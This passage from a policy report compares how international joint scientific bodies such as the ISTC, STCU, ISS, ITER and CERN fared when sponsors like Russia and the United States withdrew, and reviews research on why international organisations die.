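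By the end of 2014 the centre had financed 2,807 projects worth $881 million. About half of this money came from the United States, including funding for projects that US agencies and companies commissioned through the centre. The centre had given grants to 75,542 scientists, including nearly 61,000 Russians, who received an average of about $7,100 each over two decades.

Some of the work had little to do with weapons. Scientists at Sarov, where the Soviet Union designed its first atomic bomb, studied blood clots with European funding and an Italian collaborator, according to a project list in ISTC's *Annual Report 2013*.

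### How Russia lost interest

Schweitzer originally expected the centre to last ten years. Its annual budget had passed $70 million by 2001. Contributions for projects began to fall in 2003, and a few senior Russian officials started to ask whether their country still needed the centre. By 2006 government spokesmen were saying the weapons scientists had completed their move to civilian work. Russia's economy had recovered by then, and the state was spending more on research and scientists' pay.

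Western governments were also turning their attention to Asia and the Middle East. They were willing to continue if Russia paid more of the project costs and the centre kept its tax and customs privileges. The offer did not appeal to the Russian government, which already thought the centre's work was done.

Russian security agencies also objected because they worried about military and commercial espionage, according to WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates*. The inspections that reassured the funders also brought foreigners into Russia's weapons institutes, and Russia had less reason to put up with this once it no longer needed the money.

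The Moscow Times (2011) reported that US congressional investigators thought American money had helped Russia's weapons institutes survive by helping them recruit younger scientists and keep key staff who might otherwise have moved to the West. Ryabev's account gives this criticism some support, because he praises the centre for funding research that had lost its Russian funding and might otherwise have disappeared. This benefited Russia, but an American might reasonably have seen it as a flaw if the same laboratory also designed warheads.

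Russia gave no official reason for leaving. Schweitzer thinks the decisive factor was probably that nobody in the government would champion the centre. Its patron, the state nuclear corporation Rosatom, had become preoccupied with commercial opportunities. Economic recovery explains the timing better than the espionage complaint, which Russian officials had been making for years. Russia did not reject joint projects in general, since it stayed in the space station and in ITER, an experimental fusion reactor, even after it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

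### From six months' notice to five years

President Dmitry Medvedev ordered the withdrawal on 11 August 2010, and his office said it would take effect in six months. Arms Control Wonk (2010) predicted the centre would probably have to close. Such a quick exit would have left many projects unfinished.

The funders asked Russia for more time. In December 2010, they told it that current projects could run to their natural end only if it stayed until at least the end of 2014, according to ISTC's *Statement of the 52nd Governing Board* (2010). Russia largely agreed, saying in a diplomatic note of 13 July 2011 that it would withdraw in 2015 and that the founding agreement would remain fully in force until then.

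Russia gave up little by waiting, because foreign money continued to reach its scientists while the programme shrank. The centre funded no new Russian projects in 2013 or 2014, but it paid grants to 1,390 Russian scientists in 2013 and 437 in 2014. The last Russian projects ended in December 2014. The programme ended much more gently than KEDO, partly because the centre could still complete individual projects, such as a study of blood clots, that were useful on their own, whereas a half-built reactor was useless.

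### Equipment, repairs and files

Under the statute, if the centre cancelled a project, it had to cover the laboratory's legitimate costs and any commitments the laboratory could not get out of. A government that withdrew still owed whatever it had already committed to the administrative budget. But the statute had no rules for dividing property after a withdrawal or for replacing the host, so the two sides had to negotiate these matters while Russia was withdrawing.

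The centre had delivered equipment to Russian institutes without paying tax or customs duty, and Russia might charge both when the institutes took ownership. In ISTC's *Statement of the 55th Governing Board* (2012), the funders urged Russia to grant a single exemption for all the equipment, and the board repeated that the centre's money could not be spent on these charges. In December 2013, the board was still worried about slow transfers to institutes outside Rosatom (ISTC, 2013).

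Repairs to the Moscow headquarters were also in dispute. The centre had paid for urgent work from its own budget, and the funders expected Rosatom to reimburse it because Russia was obliged to maintain the building. The matter was also still on the board's agenda at the end of 2013.

The project records stayed in two state archives in Russia. The centre drafted rules to give approved outsiders access after Russia's withdrawal, but the funders would now need Russian cooperation to consult files about projects they had paid for.

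Most of the Moscow staff lost their jobs. The board approved large cuts in 2012, and by the end of 2013 only a core team remained. Several foreign employees moved to Kazakhstan and managed their projects from there, but the new Kazakh staff had to learn the work from the beginning. In its *Annual Report 2015*, ISTC expected their training and the overhaul of the centre's methods to continue well into 2017.

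All this was tedious, but the sums in dispute appear to have been modest. The centre had no expensive facilities or equipment and had already spent most of its money on grants.

### The move to Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan was already a member and had housed a branch office in Almaty since 1995. It offered to host the headquarters when it heard that Russia was leaving, the centre's director told The Astana Times (*ISTC to be Headquartered at Nazarbayev University in 2015*). The first plan was to use a university in Almaty, but the university and the education ministry could not agree on terms. Nazarbayev University in Astana instead provided offices, which opened in June 2014. The centre therefore had about a year to work from both cities before it closed the Moscow office in July 2015.

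Replacing the legal arrangements took longer. The remaining members signed a continuation agreement on 9 December 2015, but it did not enter into force until December 2017, almost two and a half years after the Moscow office closed. The Central Asian and Caucasian members had said in 2012 that projects in their countries could continue under the 1992 agreement, and the centre had signed a contract with Nazarbayev University for its offices. Even so, it funded fewer projects in 2015 because preparing the new agreement took priority.

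Canada, which had contributed more than $35 million, withdrew at the end of 2013, and Belarus left with Russia in 2015. The centre committed about $9 million to new projects in 2013, $3.4 million in 2014 and roughly $5.5 million in 2015.

The new agreement allows other governments to apply for membership and a seat on the board. ISTC's *Annual Report 2023* lists diplomatic privileges and exemptions from some customs duties among the benefits. The centre's recent work includes EU-funded visits across Southeast Asia to help countries prepare for medical emergencies involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials.

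*Kazakhstan* (Angelieva, 2025), a presentation by the centre's current executive director, gives a lifetime total of more than 4,700 projects and about $1.5 billion. At the end of 2015 the centre had counted 2,832 projects worth $887 million. The difference implies that it has since raised around $60 million a year, more than ten times its new project funding in 2015. The centre may have grown that quickly, but the later total may include activities that the earlier one left out.

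### What survived the move

The centre survived as a legal entity. It has kept its name and much of its membership, and its board held its 81st meeting in December 2025.

Projects in Central Asia and the Caucasus continued throughout the centre's move to Astana, but those in Russia, which had received about three-quarters of all project money, ended. The centre could move its grant office but not the Russian institutes that the office had mainly existed to fund. Relocation would be even harder for a company like Urenco, whose most valuable assets are its plants.

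It is harder to say whether the original purpose survived. Schweitzer believes the centre helped reduce the proliferation threat significantly, but he used to run it, and nobody knows how many scientists would have sold their skills without the grants. Better pay from the Russian state must also have removed much of the temptation. By 2010 the founders had probably got most of what they wanted from the centre in Russia, though the centre was only partly responsible.

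The funders still wanted contact with Russian scientists, and in 2012 they said they were open to discussing a new framework for cooperation if Russia was interested. Meanwhile the centre put its network to other uses. With its sister body, the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine (STCU), it ran six projects on monitoring and cleaning up contamination from the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident. Keeping weapons scientists away from foreign buyers was no longer the centre's main purpose, and it has lasted partly because it took on a broader one.

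### The Ukrainian centre loses a funder

The STCU dates from 1993 and does similar work in Ukraine and other former Soviet states. Ukraine still hosts it, but the United States, a founding funder, is leaving. On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered American withdrawal from 66 international organisations. The official text in the Federal Register (2026) lists the STCU but not the ISTC.

The Trump administration's general explanation does not account for this difference. According to ASIL (2026), Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the listed organisations redundant, mismanaged, ineffective or contrary to American interests. Reviews of other bodies were still under way, so the ISTC's absence from the January list did not guarantee continued American support.

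The order told government departments to take immediate steps to withdraw as soon as possible, so American membership did not end at once (McBrien, *Trump Orders U.S. Withdrawal from International Organizations and Treaties*, 2026). The Kyiv Independent warned that the STCU might run short of money for research (*Trump pulls US from 66 wasteful international organizations, targeting Venice Commission, UN*). But the center has other income. In September 2025 it trained emergency medical staff in Azerbaijan under an EU-funded programme (Euromaidan Press, *Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center that kept Soviet weapons scientists*, 2026).

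The STCU was also formally better prepared for a member's departure. Its founding agreement, in the National Research Council's *Agreement to Establish a Science and Technology Center in Ukraine* (1996), calls for rules on allocating property when a member withdraws; the ISTC's statute had no such rules. These rules cannot replace American money, but the STCU does not have to find a new headquarters or negotiate tax privileges with a new host. Its work can continue if the European Union and other funders are willing to pay for it.

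## The space station and ITER: joint projects after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine

Russia left the science centre in peacetime, mostly because it no longer needed the money. Its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 strained the joint projects it still belonged to much more. The United States, Canada, Japan and most of Europe imposed sanctions on Russia but kept running the International Space Station (ISS) with it. Russia also stayed in ITER, the fusion reactor that seven partners are building in southern France. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, ended its cooperation with Russia in November 2024.

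One explanation for the difference is that partners stay together when each needs something only the other can supply. The space station is the best evidence for this.

### A station made of national parts

The station has no secretariat, and nobody owns the whole of it. Officiële Bekendmakingen's *Verdrag tussen Canada, Lidstaten van het Europees Ruimte-Agentschap, Japan, de Russische Federatie* (1998), from the Dutch government's treaty series, reproduces the agreement that the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and eleven European governments signed in January 1998. Each partner owns the modules it supplies and keeps jurisdiction over them and over its own nationals anywhere on board (Articles 5 and 6). An American in the Russian living quarters, for example, remains under American jurisdiction even though Russia has jurisdiction over the module.

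NASA coordinates the programme and sets the overall safety requirements. Each of the other partners writes the detailed requirements for its own modules and can decide alone on design questions that affect nothing else (Article 7).

The partners pay for their own modules and share the common running costs, and under the agreement they are to barter services where they can instead of exchanging money (Article 15). Their promises to pay depend on annual budgets, as those of KEDO's members did. But most of the money Congress votes for the station goes to NASA and American contractors, which gives Congress a reason to renew the funding that it never had for reactors in North Korea.

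A partner can leave the space station agreement on one year's written notice, and the others must then try to agree terms with it (Article 28). If Canada leaves, it must ensure that the United States can keep using Canadian equipment, including the robotic arm, in return for compensation. Russia has no such duty under the agreement, so the remaining partners would have to bargain for the use of the Russian modules. The agreement has no procedure for expelling a partner.

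### Propulsion, power and crew

The station flies low enough for traces of the atmosphere to slow it down, and without regular pushes it would eventually fall to Earth. The agreement's annex made Russia and Europe responsible for supplying spacecraft that could provide those pushes. Europe's last such cargo ship flew in 2014. Since then, the engines of Russia's Progress cargo ships and of Zvezda, the main Russian service module, have provided most of the pushes.

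Russia depends on the American side too. American solar panels supply much of the Russian segment's electricity, and American gyroscopes keep the station pointing the right way without using fuel. The gyroscopes can absorb only a limited amount of turning force before thrusters, usually Russian ones, have to relieve them. A Russian company built Zarya, the module that joins the two segments, but the United States paid for it and owns it.

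At least one Russian and one American must be aboard at all times to operate the station's two segments, according to *Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030*, an article on the news site SpacePolicyOnline.com.

American dependence on Russia had already begun to weaken by 2022. From 2011 until SpaceX's Crew Dragon began carrying astronauts in 2020, NASA had to buy seats on Russia's Soyuz. In June 2022 an American Cygnus cargo ship raised the station's orbit, and SpaceX's cargo ships have since done the same. NASA has also hired SpaceX to build the craft that will bring the station down. These vehicles could replace some of what Russia supplies, but nobody has run the station without the Russian segment, and Russia could not easily detach its modules and keep them working.

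### Threats to leave, and longer commitments

On the day of the invasion, President Biden announced sanctions that he said would degrade Russia's space programme. Dmitry Rogozin, then head of the Russian space agency, Roscosmos, publicly asked who would stop the station from falling uncontrolled onto the United States or Europe if they blocked cooperation with Russia. He repeated such threats for months. In July 2022, Roscosmos released pictures of cosmonauts on the station with the flags of two Russian-backed separatist territories in Ukraine, and NASA rebuked it.

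The same month, the two agencies signed an agreement to fly one another's crews without payment. A Russian travels on each Crew Dragon and an American on each Soyuz, so that a problem with one vehicle does not leave either segment of the station without its operators. Rogozin lost his job the day the agreement was signed. Less than two weeks later his successor, Yuri Borisov, told President Putin that Russia would leave the station "after 2024". He set no date, and Russia gave no formal notice. In 2023 Russia committed to staying until 2028.

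The other partners had agreed on 2030, so for three years the sponsors had different end dates. This did little harm because none of the dates was close. In July 2026 NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, went to Russia's launch site at Baikonur, in Kazakhstan, and Dmitry Bakanov, the current head of Roscosmos, accepted 2030. The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026) reports that the two countries have worked out a joint programme to end flights in late 2030. Bakanov told Russia's prime minister in September that the Americans had asked for the extension, according to Vedomosti's *Баканов* (2026).

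The crew exchanges now run to 2030 as well. Kommersant's *«Роскосмос» и NASA в четвертый раз продлили перекрестные полеты на МКС* reports four extensions since 2022 and quotes Bakanov as saying that relations over the station, at least, had not broken down. The American astronaut Chris Williams returned on a Soyuz in July 2026 after 241 days in space with two Russians.

Neither side has a replacement for the ISS yet. Russia plans to launch the first module of its own station in 2028, and Roscosmos expects the project to cost almost 610 billion roubles (about $6.35 billion), according to Infobae's *Rusia aprueba extender la explotación de su segmento en la EEI* (2026). NASA wants to rent space on commercial stations and asked companies for final proposals in October 2026. It expects to award the first contracts in spring 2027, which leaves less than four years to build a replacement before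 the ISS closes. The wish to avoid a gap between stations probably explains the extension at least as well as any continuing belief in the partnership. The two governments have discussed common technical standards and help in emergencies, but they are not planning a joint successor.

### The leak in the Russian segment

The agencies' most serious technical dispute since 2022 concerns a small chamber connecting the rear of the Zvezda module to a docking port, which has been leaking air since 2019. Portfolio's *Megálljt parancsolt az Egyesült Államok Oroszországnak* (2026) reports that the chamber lost about half a kilogram a day until February 2024, when the rate doubled, and that the leak peaked at 1.7 kilograms a day that April. Russian engineers mainly blame metal fatigue from tiny vibrations, while NASA suspects several causes, including pressure, stresses left in the metal and the properties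 of the material. The agencies have also disagreed about repairs. On Roscosmos's instructions, two cosmonauts tried to reach a suspected crack with a saw, which NASA's specialists considered too dangerous.

In June 2026, five of the seven people aboard the space station took shelter in a Crew Dragon while the other two prepared for major repairs. Roscosmos then decided to apply more sealant instead. NASA could move its own astronauts to safety, but it could not order a repair because the chamber was Russian.

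The Insider's *«Роскосмос» законсервирует переходную камеру на модуле «Звезда»* reports that in October a Russian launch analyst, Georgy Trishkin, citing his own sources, wrote on Telegram that NASA had pressed Roscosmos into closing the chamber. Bakanov denied on 29 October that his agency was mothballing anything. Kommersant's *Глава «Роскосмоса» опроверг сообщения о консервации модуля «Звезда» на МКС* reports that his deputy, Sergei Krikalev, said the pressure in the chamber was 200 to 250 millimetres of mercury, about a third of normal, and that ships could still refuel the station and correct its orbit from there.

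The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. The crew can't carry cargo through a chamber at a third of normal pressure, however Roscosmos describes it, but its pipes and docking port still work. Because of the closure, the next cargo ship, Progress MS-36, was due to dock at a different module to unload before moving to Zvezda, Zak writes in *Progress MS-36 first to avoid unload through Zvezda*. TASS's *Progress cargo spacecraft carrying Teledroid robot docks with ISS* reports that the ship arrived on 26 November with 750 kilograms of fuel for the station. The agencies seem to have found an arrangement that protects the crew and keeps the Russian propulsion without settling their disagreement about the cracks.

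### If one partner damages another's module

NASA cannot claim compensation from Roscosmos for the working time NASA astronauts lost during the leak. The partners' cross-waiver (Article 16) bars claims between them for physical damage, lost revenue and lost use of equipment.

Suppose a Progress ship with faulty software hits the station's Japanese laboratory. Repairs cost Japan $200 million. The collision also destroys an American university's experiment and injures a NASA astronaut.

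Japan pays for its own repairs because it has waived any claim against Russia, the company that wrote the software and the employees of both. It also cannot use the 1972 Liability Convention, which would otherwise let one state claim against another for damage by a space object. The university cannot sue either, because NASA had to make its users sign the same waiver. If NASA did not get that waiver, the university might sue the Russian company, and the waiver between the states would not stop a claim against the United States for the omission.

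The astronaut can sue, since the waiver does not cover a person's own injuries. But if the American government compensates her and takes over her claim, it cannot pursue that claim against Russia. The waiver also does not cover people on the ground who are hurt by the wreckage, and the partners would have to consult about who pays them.

If a Russian controller steered the ship into the laboratory on purpose, the waiver would not apply, because it excludes wilful misconduct. Japan would still have trouble collecting damages. The partners must consult about a dispute, but it goes to arbitration only if those concerned agree (Article 23).

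KEDO's liability rules depended on a promise of payment from a country with little money. Under the cross-waiver, partners do not owe each other money after an accident, so they have no debt to argue about. The waiver also stays in force after a partner withdraws. The drawback is that a careless partner does not pay for the harm it causes, though the risk to its own crew and modules gives it a strong reason to be careful. In July 2021, for example, two Russians were among the seven people aboard when a newly docked Russian module, Nauka, fired its thrusters by mistake and turned the whole station.

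### Paying for ITER in parts

ITER is meant to show that fusion, the process that powers the sun, can be a practical source of energy. It is a joint body in the full sense, with legal personality, its own staff and a council of its members. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006) reproduces its founding agreement. The parties to the agreement are Euratom (for the European Union), China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States.

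Members contribute some cash and staff, but most of what they owe is in kind. ITER's central organisation sets the specifications for a component. The member responsible for it then orders it through its own "domestic agency", usually from its own industry, and ships it to France. The member receives credit for a value the partners agreed in advance, whatever the component really cost, so nobody knows exactly what ITER costs. Governments like this arrangement because they spend the money at home and their companies learn to make fusion equipment.

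Europe pays almost half the construction cost and the other six members split the rest equally, according to Law Insider's *The ITER Project Clause Samples*, which repeats the project's own description. That comes to about 9% each. The division of manufacturing also reflects a political bargain. Europe and Japan both wanted to host the reactor, and when Europe won, it gave Japanese suppliers part of its own share of the components, worth about 10% of the construction cost. According to the European Commission, Europe also promised €339 million for joint research in Japan and support for a Japanese director-general.

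The ITER agreement makes it hard to leave. No party could give notice of withdrawal during the first ten years, which ended in October 2017, and Europe, as host, can never withdraw. Notice takes effect at the end of the following financial year. A party that leaves still owes its whole contribution to construction, and one that leaves after the reactor starts running must also help pay to dismantle it (Article 26). Leaving therefore saves very little money, at least on paper.

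A single member also cannot stop the work by withholding its vote on the yearly budget, whereas a KEDO founder could. If the council fails to reach consensus, it decides by votes weighted by contribution. But raising the total budget, changing the cost shares or admitting a new member requires unanimity (Article 6).

Enforcement is the weak point. The council's chair can mediate a dispute, but arbitration again requires both sides' consent (Article 25). A government that refused to pay would be breaking its commitment, and the others could do little except object.

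### How the United States left and came back

The United States had already left ITER once, before construction began. It had been designing the reactor with Europe, Japan and Russia since the early 1990s. The cost was rising and many American physicists doubted the design, so Congress cut off funding in 1998 and the United States withdrew the following year. The remaining partners produced a smaller design at roughly half the cost. President George W. Bush announced in January 2003 that the United States would rejoin.

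The United States could leave and rejoin ITER easily because no agreement obliged it to help build anything, and the partners' drawings and research results remained usable after it left. Its departure may even have helped the project by forcing the others to choose a cheaper machine.

The 2006 agreement was supposed to prevent a repeat. But in December 2007, two months after it took effect, Congress provided less than $11 million of the $160 million the Bush administration had requested for ITER that year. The United States remained a member and later resumed its work. The duty to pay did not make Congress provide the money on time, but the outstanding debt gave later Congresses a reason to catch up.

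### Russian magnets and the price of sharing the work

Russia kept delivering to ITER after the invasion. It has supplied superconducting cable and devices for heating the fuel. Its largest item was a ring-shaped magnet about nine metres across, which left St Petersburg by ship in November 2022 and reached the site in February 2023. Without it, the other members would have had to find a new manufacturer and wait years for a replacement. Russia had already paid to make the magnet and would have lost its share of the research by keeping it.

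The same arrangement makes ITER slow and expensive. Korean and European manufacturers split the work on the steel chamber that holds the fuel. Workers must weld its nine sections together to within millimetres. Europe and Japan split the main magnet coils. The edges of the first sections from Korea did not match the specifications closely enough, so the assemblers had to stop and repair them in France. Cracks in cooling pipes from another supplier caused further delay. A single buyer could have given each job to one manufacturer and made it responsible for the fit.

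In 2006 the partners expected to start ITER in about 2016, but by 2016 the date had moved to 2025. The *2021 ITER financial report* scheduled a further revision for June 2022, after managers had examined delays in manufacturing and transport. The new plan did not appear until 2024. It moved the start of research to 2034, delayed the experiments with the most powerful fuel mixture from 2035 to 2039, and added about €5 billion to the cost.

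The division of labour cannot explain all of this. The pandemic closed factories, and nobody had built a fusion reactor of this size before, so a country working alone would surely have made expensive mistakes too. But the partners accepted duplicated factories and awkward joins from the beginning so that every member's industry could take part.

### CERN lets its agreement run out

Russia had worked with CERN for decades, but was never a member state and had no vote on its council. Its institutes took part through a cooperation agreement that renewed automatically every five years unless one side objected. The council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022 and announced in June that it did not intend to renew the agreement. Cooperation ended on 30 November 2024, when the agreement expired.

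About 500 scientists with Russian affiliations lost their place in CERN's experiments unless they moved to an institute elsewhere. CERN had to find other people to finish equipment that Russian groups had promised for upgrades to its main accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider. But it had more than two years to prepare, and the accelerator did not need Russian parts to keep running. CERN still kept its agreement with an international institute at Dubna, near Moscow, whose leading member is Russia, and some Ukrainian scientists objected strongly.

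### How much dependence explains

The three projects fit the theory. Russia stayed in the ISS and ITER, where its partners would have struggled to replace it, and had to leave CERN, where they could manage without it. But the rules also differed. CERN's council only had to let its agreement with Russia lapse. Neither the ISS agreement nor ITER's has a clause for expelling a member, and every ITER member, including Russia, must ratify any amendment to ITER's agreement. China and India, which did not join the sanctions, also sit on ITER's council, while Ukraine is an associate member of CERN. Even if Russia had contributed nothing useful to ITER, its critics there would have struggled to remove it.

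ExoMars is a harder case for the theory. The joint European and Russian mission was to launch a European rover on a Russian rocket in September 2022 and land it on Mars with a Russian craft. The European Space Agency depended heavily on Russia, but it suspended the cooperation within a month of the invasion and later ended it. The decision delayed the launch until at least 2028 and required a new lander. But the rover could wait in storage, while the station had people aboard and needed fuel and electricity every week. Dependence seems to protect a project best when a break would immediately damage both sides. A government that is angry enough may accept a break that would only cause delay.

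Dependence also gave Rogozin leverage, but his threats encouraged NASA to look harder for other ways to raise the station's orbit. Each alternative it finds weakens the next threat and makes the partnership less necessary. The partnership has continued so far. The Americans asked for the extension to 2030 after acquiring their own crew ships and testing their own means of propulsion, which suggests that convenience and the lack of a successor station also mattered.

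Rivals can probably share a space station in large part because it does not help them fight one another. The station's partners exchange the data they need to make their modules fit and work safely together. They can refuse to transfer anything their export laws forbid, as can ITER's members. By contrast, a partner in an enrichment plant or a project to develop advanced AI might gain something it could use against the others.

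Cooperation on the ISS is not completely separate from military affairs. Lapointe (2026) reports in *Ukraine Strikes Rocket Factory Critical to Russia's Space Program* that in August 2026 Ukrainian missiles damaged the factory in Samara that assembles Soyuz rockets. These rockets carry crews and cargo to the ISS and also launch Russian military satellites. Through Roscosmos, the station brings steady business to an industry that Russia's armed forces rely on, and Washington has evidently decided to tolerate this.

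CERN's research has little direct military value either, and its council still ended its cooperation with Russia. Low military value may therefore make it easier for rivals to keep a project going, but it does not give them a reason to. The station's partners had a reason because they relied on each other for fuel, electricity and crews. Neither the station nor ITER has tested whether a similar need could keep rivals working together on a technology that might decide a war.

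## What separated the bodies that lasted from those that ended

The six main cases differ in almost every rule that might explain how long a joint body lasts.

| Body | Who could stop the work | Income | Where the assets are | Cost of leaving | Rule on liability and claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEDO | Any founder | Voluntary contributions, approved yearly | North Korea and suppliers' factories | Almost none | North Korean operator liable for accidents; members exempt |
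| Urenco | Any of three governments, but only for new exports, sites or owners | Sales under long contracts | The three founding states and the United States | A year's notice, then negotiations | Disputes go to the governments, then usually to arbitration |
| Eurodif | France | Sales of enrichment | France | For Iran, a loan frozen for years | Contract claims in arbitration and French courts |
| ISTC | Any founder, or the country hosting a project | Government grants | Scientists' own institutes | Money already committed | The centre covered a cancelled project's commitments |
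| Space station | In practice, the United States or Russia | National budgets | In orbit; each partner owns its modules | Loss of a station nobody can yet replace | Partners waive claims against one another |
| ITER | No single member by vote, though a missing part delays everyone | Parts, staff and some cash | France | The whole construction share | A leaver's debt remains; arbitration needs consent |

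Their fates differ too, depending on which measure of durability one uses.

| Body | Legal entity | Operations | Original purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEDO | Survives to settle its debts | Construction stopped in 2003 | Lost, after an eight-year plutonium freeze |
| Urenco | Survives | Expanding | Fuel supply kept; secrecy breached in the 1970s |
| Eurodif | Outlasted the quarrel with Iran | Enriched uranium until 2012 | Kept for France, lost for Iran |
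| ISTC | Survives in Kazakhstan | Ended in Russia, continued elsewhere | Largely achieved in Russia, then broadened |
| Space station | Agreement in force | Flying until 2030 | Kept |
| ITER | Survives | Under construction | Still possible, but very late |

All six legal entities came through their crises, even KEDO's, yet legal survival is what most statistical research on international organisations measures.

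### How often international organisations die

In *Death of international organizations*, the political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni traced 561 organisations that states founded between 1815 and 2005. Each had at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings. By 2015, 218 (39%) had died, at an average age of 23. Members dissolved 58 outright, successors replaced another 61, and 48 faded away. She counted an organisation as dead once it had shown no sign of activity for more than ten years.

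About 29% of existing international organisations died in the 1940s and 18% in the 1990s, but only 5% in the 1980s. Of the 47 that existed in 1914, 16 died during the First World War or in the decade after the peace settlement. The survivors had 14 members on average, compared with seven for those that died. Technical organisations did best, losing only two out of 19, but many of these did work of little military importance, such as standardising postal rates, unlike uranium enrichment.

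Gray also found that, among international economic organisations from 1950 onwards, about 52% were functioning, 10% were essentially dead and 38% were what she calls zombies, which barely function.

Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, tested whether an organisation's design affects its survival. They drew 150 organisations from a list of 534, and added prominent ones, such as NATO, that the draw had missed. By 2014, 36 of the 150 had died, successors had replaced 16, and other organisations had absorbed nine.

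Their method, a Cox model, estimates an organisation's hazard, which is its risk of dying in a given year if it has survived until then. The model multiplies a baseline risk by a factor for each feature of the organisation:

hazard at age t = baseline hazard at age t × e^(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Each x is a feature, such as having a large secretariat, and each b is its estimated effect. In one of the full models, which covers 1945 to 2014, b was −2.22 for having more than 50 permanent staff. Since e^−2.22 is about 0.11, organisations with a large secretariat had a yearly risk of death about 89% lower than otherwise similar ones without one. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range of roughly 41% to 98% lower. Only four large organisations in the sample died, including the League of Nations and Comecon, the Soviet bloc's economic organisation.

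Gaps in the staff data may exaggerate this effect. Debre and Dijkstra found exact numbers for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the others had failed. They classed these others as small unless the literature suggested a sizeable staff. An obscure organisation that disappeared long ago could therefore be classed as small just because nobody had recorded its staff.

Withdrawal clauses had no detectable effect on survival. Organisations that used majority voting were more likely to end in their early years than those that required consensus, but less likely to end after roughly a decade. Debre and Dijkstra suggest that stable voting coalitions may take time to form.

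Researchers disagree about how much outside shocks matter. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's follow-up study, *What Kills International Organizations?*, names them as a leading cause of death, whereas Debre and Dijkstra found no significant effect of war between members. These findings can be reconciled, because Debre and Dijkstra tested for fighting between an organisation's own members in a given year, but a war can make an organisation irrelevant even if its members are on the same side. They also acknowledge that three of the four large organisations died after massive shocks. Large size does protect organisations in ordinary times, according to *The Death of Major International Organizations*, which found that major ones dissolve at considerably lower rates than minor ones but still identified 21 major ones that had died since 1815.

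### What happens when a member withdraws

International organisations usually survive the departure of one member. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) examined 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014, and later extended the data to 2020. On average, a withdrawal did not raise an organisation's risk of death, but the withdrawal of a founding member did. Surprisingly, organisations were more likely to survive after an economically powerful member left. The case studies suggest that such a departure can prompt reforms or leave the remaining members more united.

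Withdrawals are also rarer and less final than the news suggests. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) count 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year worldwide, and find no recent increase. About half of the countries that left an organisation later returned, and by some calculations about 90% of threats to leave did not lead to withdrawal. They conclude that governments mostly use withdrawal to bargain for changes. The governments most likely to leave want different policies from the other members, or are losing power and expect to have less influence later.

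Those counts end before the January 2026 order withdrawing the United States from 66 bodies, 31 in the United Nations and 35 outside it, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026). A list that long is unprecedented, but von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that it includes only a handful of the about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations the United States belongs to. It is too early to know how many of the 66 will be seriously damaged.

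Formal withdrawals may be the wrong thing to count for joint technology bodies, because that count would miss KEDO's collapse. The American order also requires government departments to stop taking part and paying, and either could hurt a body well before the United States formally leaves.

### The arithmetic of vetoes

Suppose that each of a joint body's four sponsors has a 3% chance every year of permanently losing interest, independently of the others. The chance that a particular sponsor is still interested after ten years is 0.97^10, or about 74%. The chance that all four are is 0.97^40, or about 30%, and the chance that exactly three are is 4 × 0.74³ × 0.26, or about 42%. The chance that at least three are still interested is therefore about 72%.

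A body that any one of its four sponsors can stop therefore has a 30% chance of lasting ten years, even though each sponsor looks fairly reliable on its own. A body that can survive the loss of one sponsor has a 72% chance. Over twenty years, the chances fall to 9% and 38%.

The assumption that sponsors leave independently matters a great deal, because a war or a broken bargain can drive out several at once. If each sponsor's total risk of leaving stays at 3% a year, but two percentage points of that come from a crisis that would drive out all four together, the body with vetoes has a 54% chance of lasting ten years and the other has a 78% chance. If sponsors only ever leave together, both have a 74% chance.

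Shared shocks improve the odds for the body with vetoes, because one departure ends it and further departures on the same day do no more harm. They also reduce the advantage of being able to survive losing one member. At KEDO, for example, the enrichment dispute of 2002 helped turn both Washington and Tokyo against the reactors, so a rule that let the project continue without one founder might not have saved it.

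The calculation also treats sponsors as interchangeable, but they rarely are. The ISTC lost Canada without much disruption, but when it lost Russia it had to leave the country where most of its scientists worked. A voting rule can let the other sponsors continue without one sponsor's consent, but it cannot replace that sponsor's territory or technology. The assumption that sponsors leave permanently is too pessimistic, because about half of the countries that withdraw from international organisations later return, though this helps only if the work can wait for them.

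### Five possible explanations

A body with its own income should be less vulnerable to changes in its sponsors' support. Urenco, for example, kept selling enrichment after Germany gave up nuclear power. *Death of international organizations* describes an older example, the European commission that managed shipping on the lower Danube, which collected dues from ships and could borrow on private markets. It survived the First World War, although Germany, Austria, Russia and Turkey lost their places on it, and lasted until 1939. The space station fits this explanation worst, because it depends on national budgets yet has survived a much more serious quarrel than any Urenco has faced. Relying on annual budgets may be less risky when people at home depend on the spending, as NASA's contractors do.

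Mutual technical dependence explains well why the space station lasted. It fits ExoMars worst, because Europe suspended that mission despite relying on Russia's rocket and landing craft. It also fits Eurodif poorly, since that venture survived because France did not need Iran.

ITER offers a good test of whether a binding duty to pay keeps a state in a joint body. The United States left after Congress cut off funding in 1998, but stayed after Congress withheld most of the money in 2007, when the country had already signed an agreement to pay. The comparison is imperfect because the reactor had become much cheaper by 2007, and the president who had brought the country back was still in office. Eurodif fits this explanation worst, since firm contracts did not keep Iran paying after its revolution.

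Being able to change its purpose helped the ISTC, which found other work after its Russian projects ended. Gray notes that organisations can persist by taking on missions outside their founding charters. Debre and Dijkstra found that as organisations age, those with a single task become more likely to end than those with a general purpose, though this result was statistically significant in only one of their models. ITER is the clearest exception, because it exists to build one machine and is many years late, yet has kept all its members. The explanation is also partly circular. A body that can adopt any purpose may survive for decades without giving its founders what they wanted.

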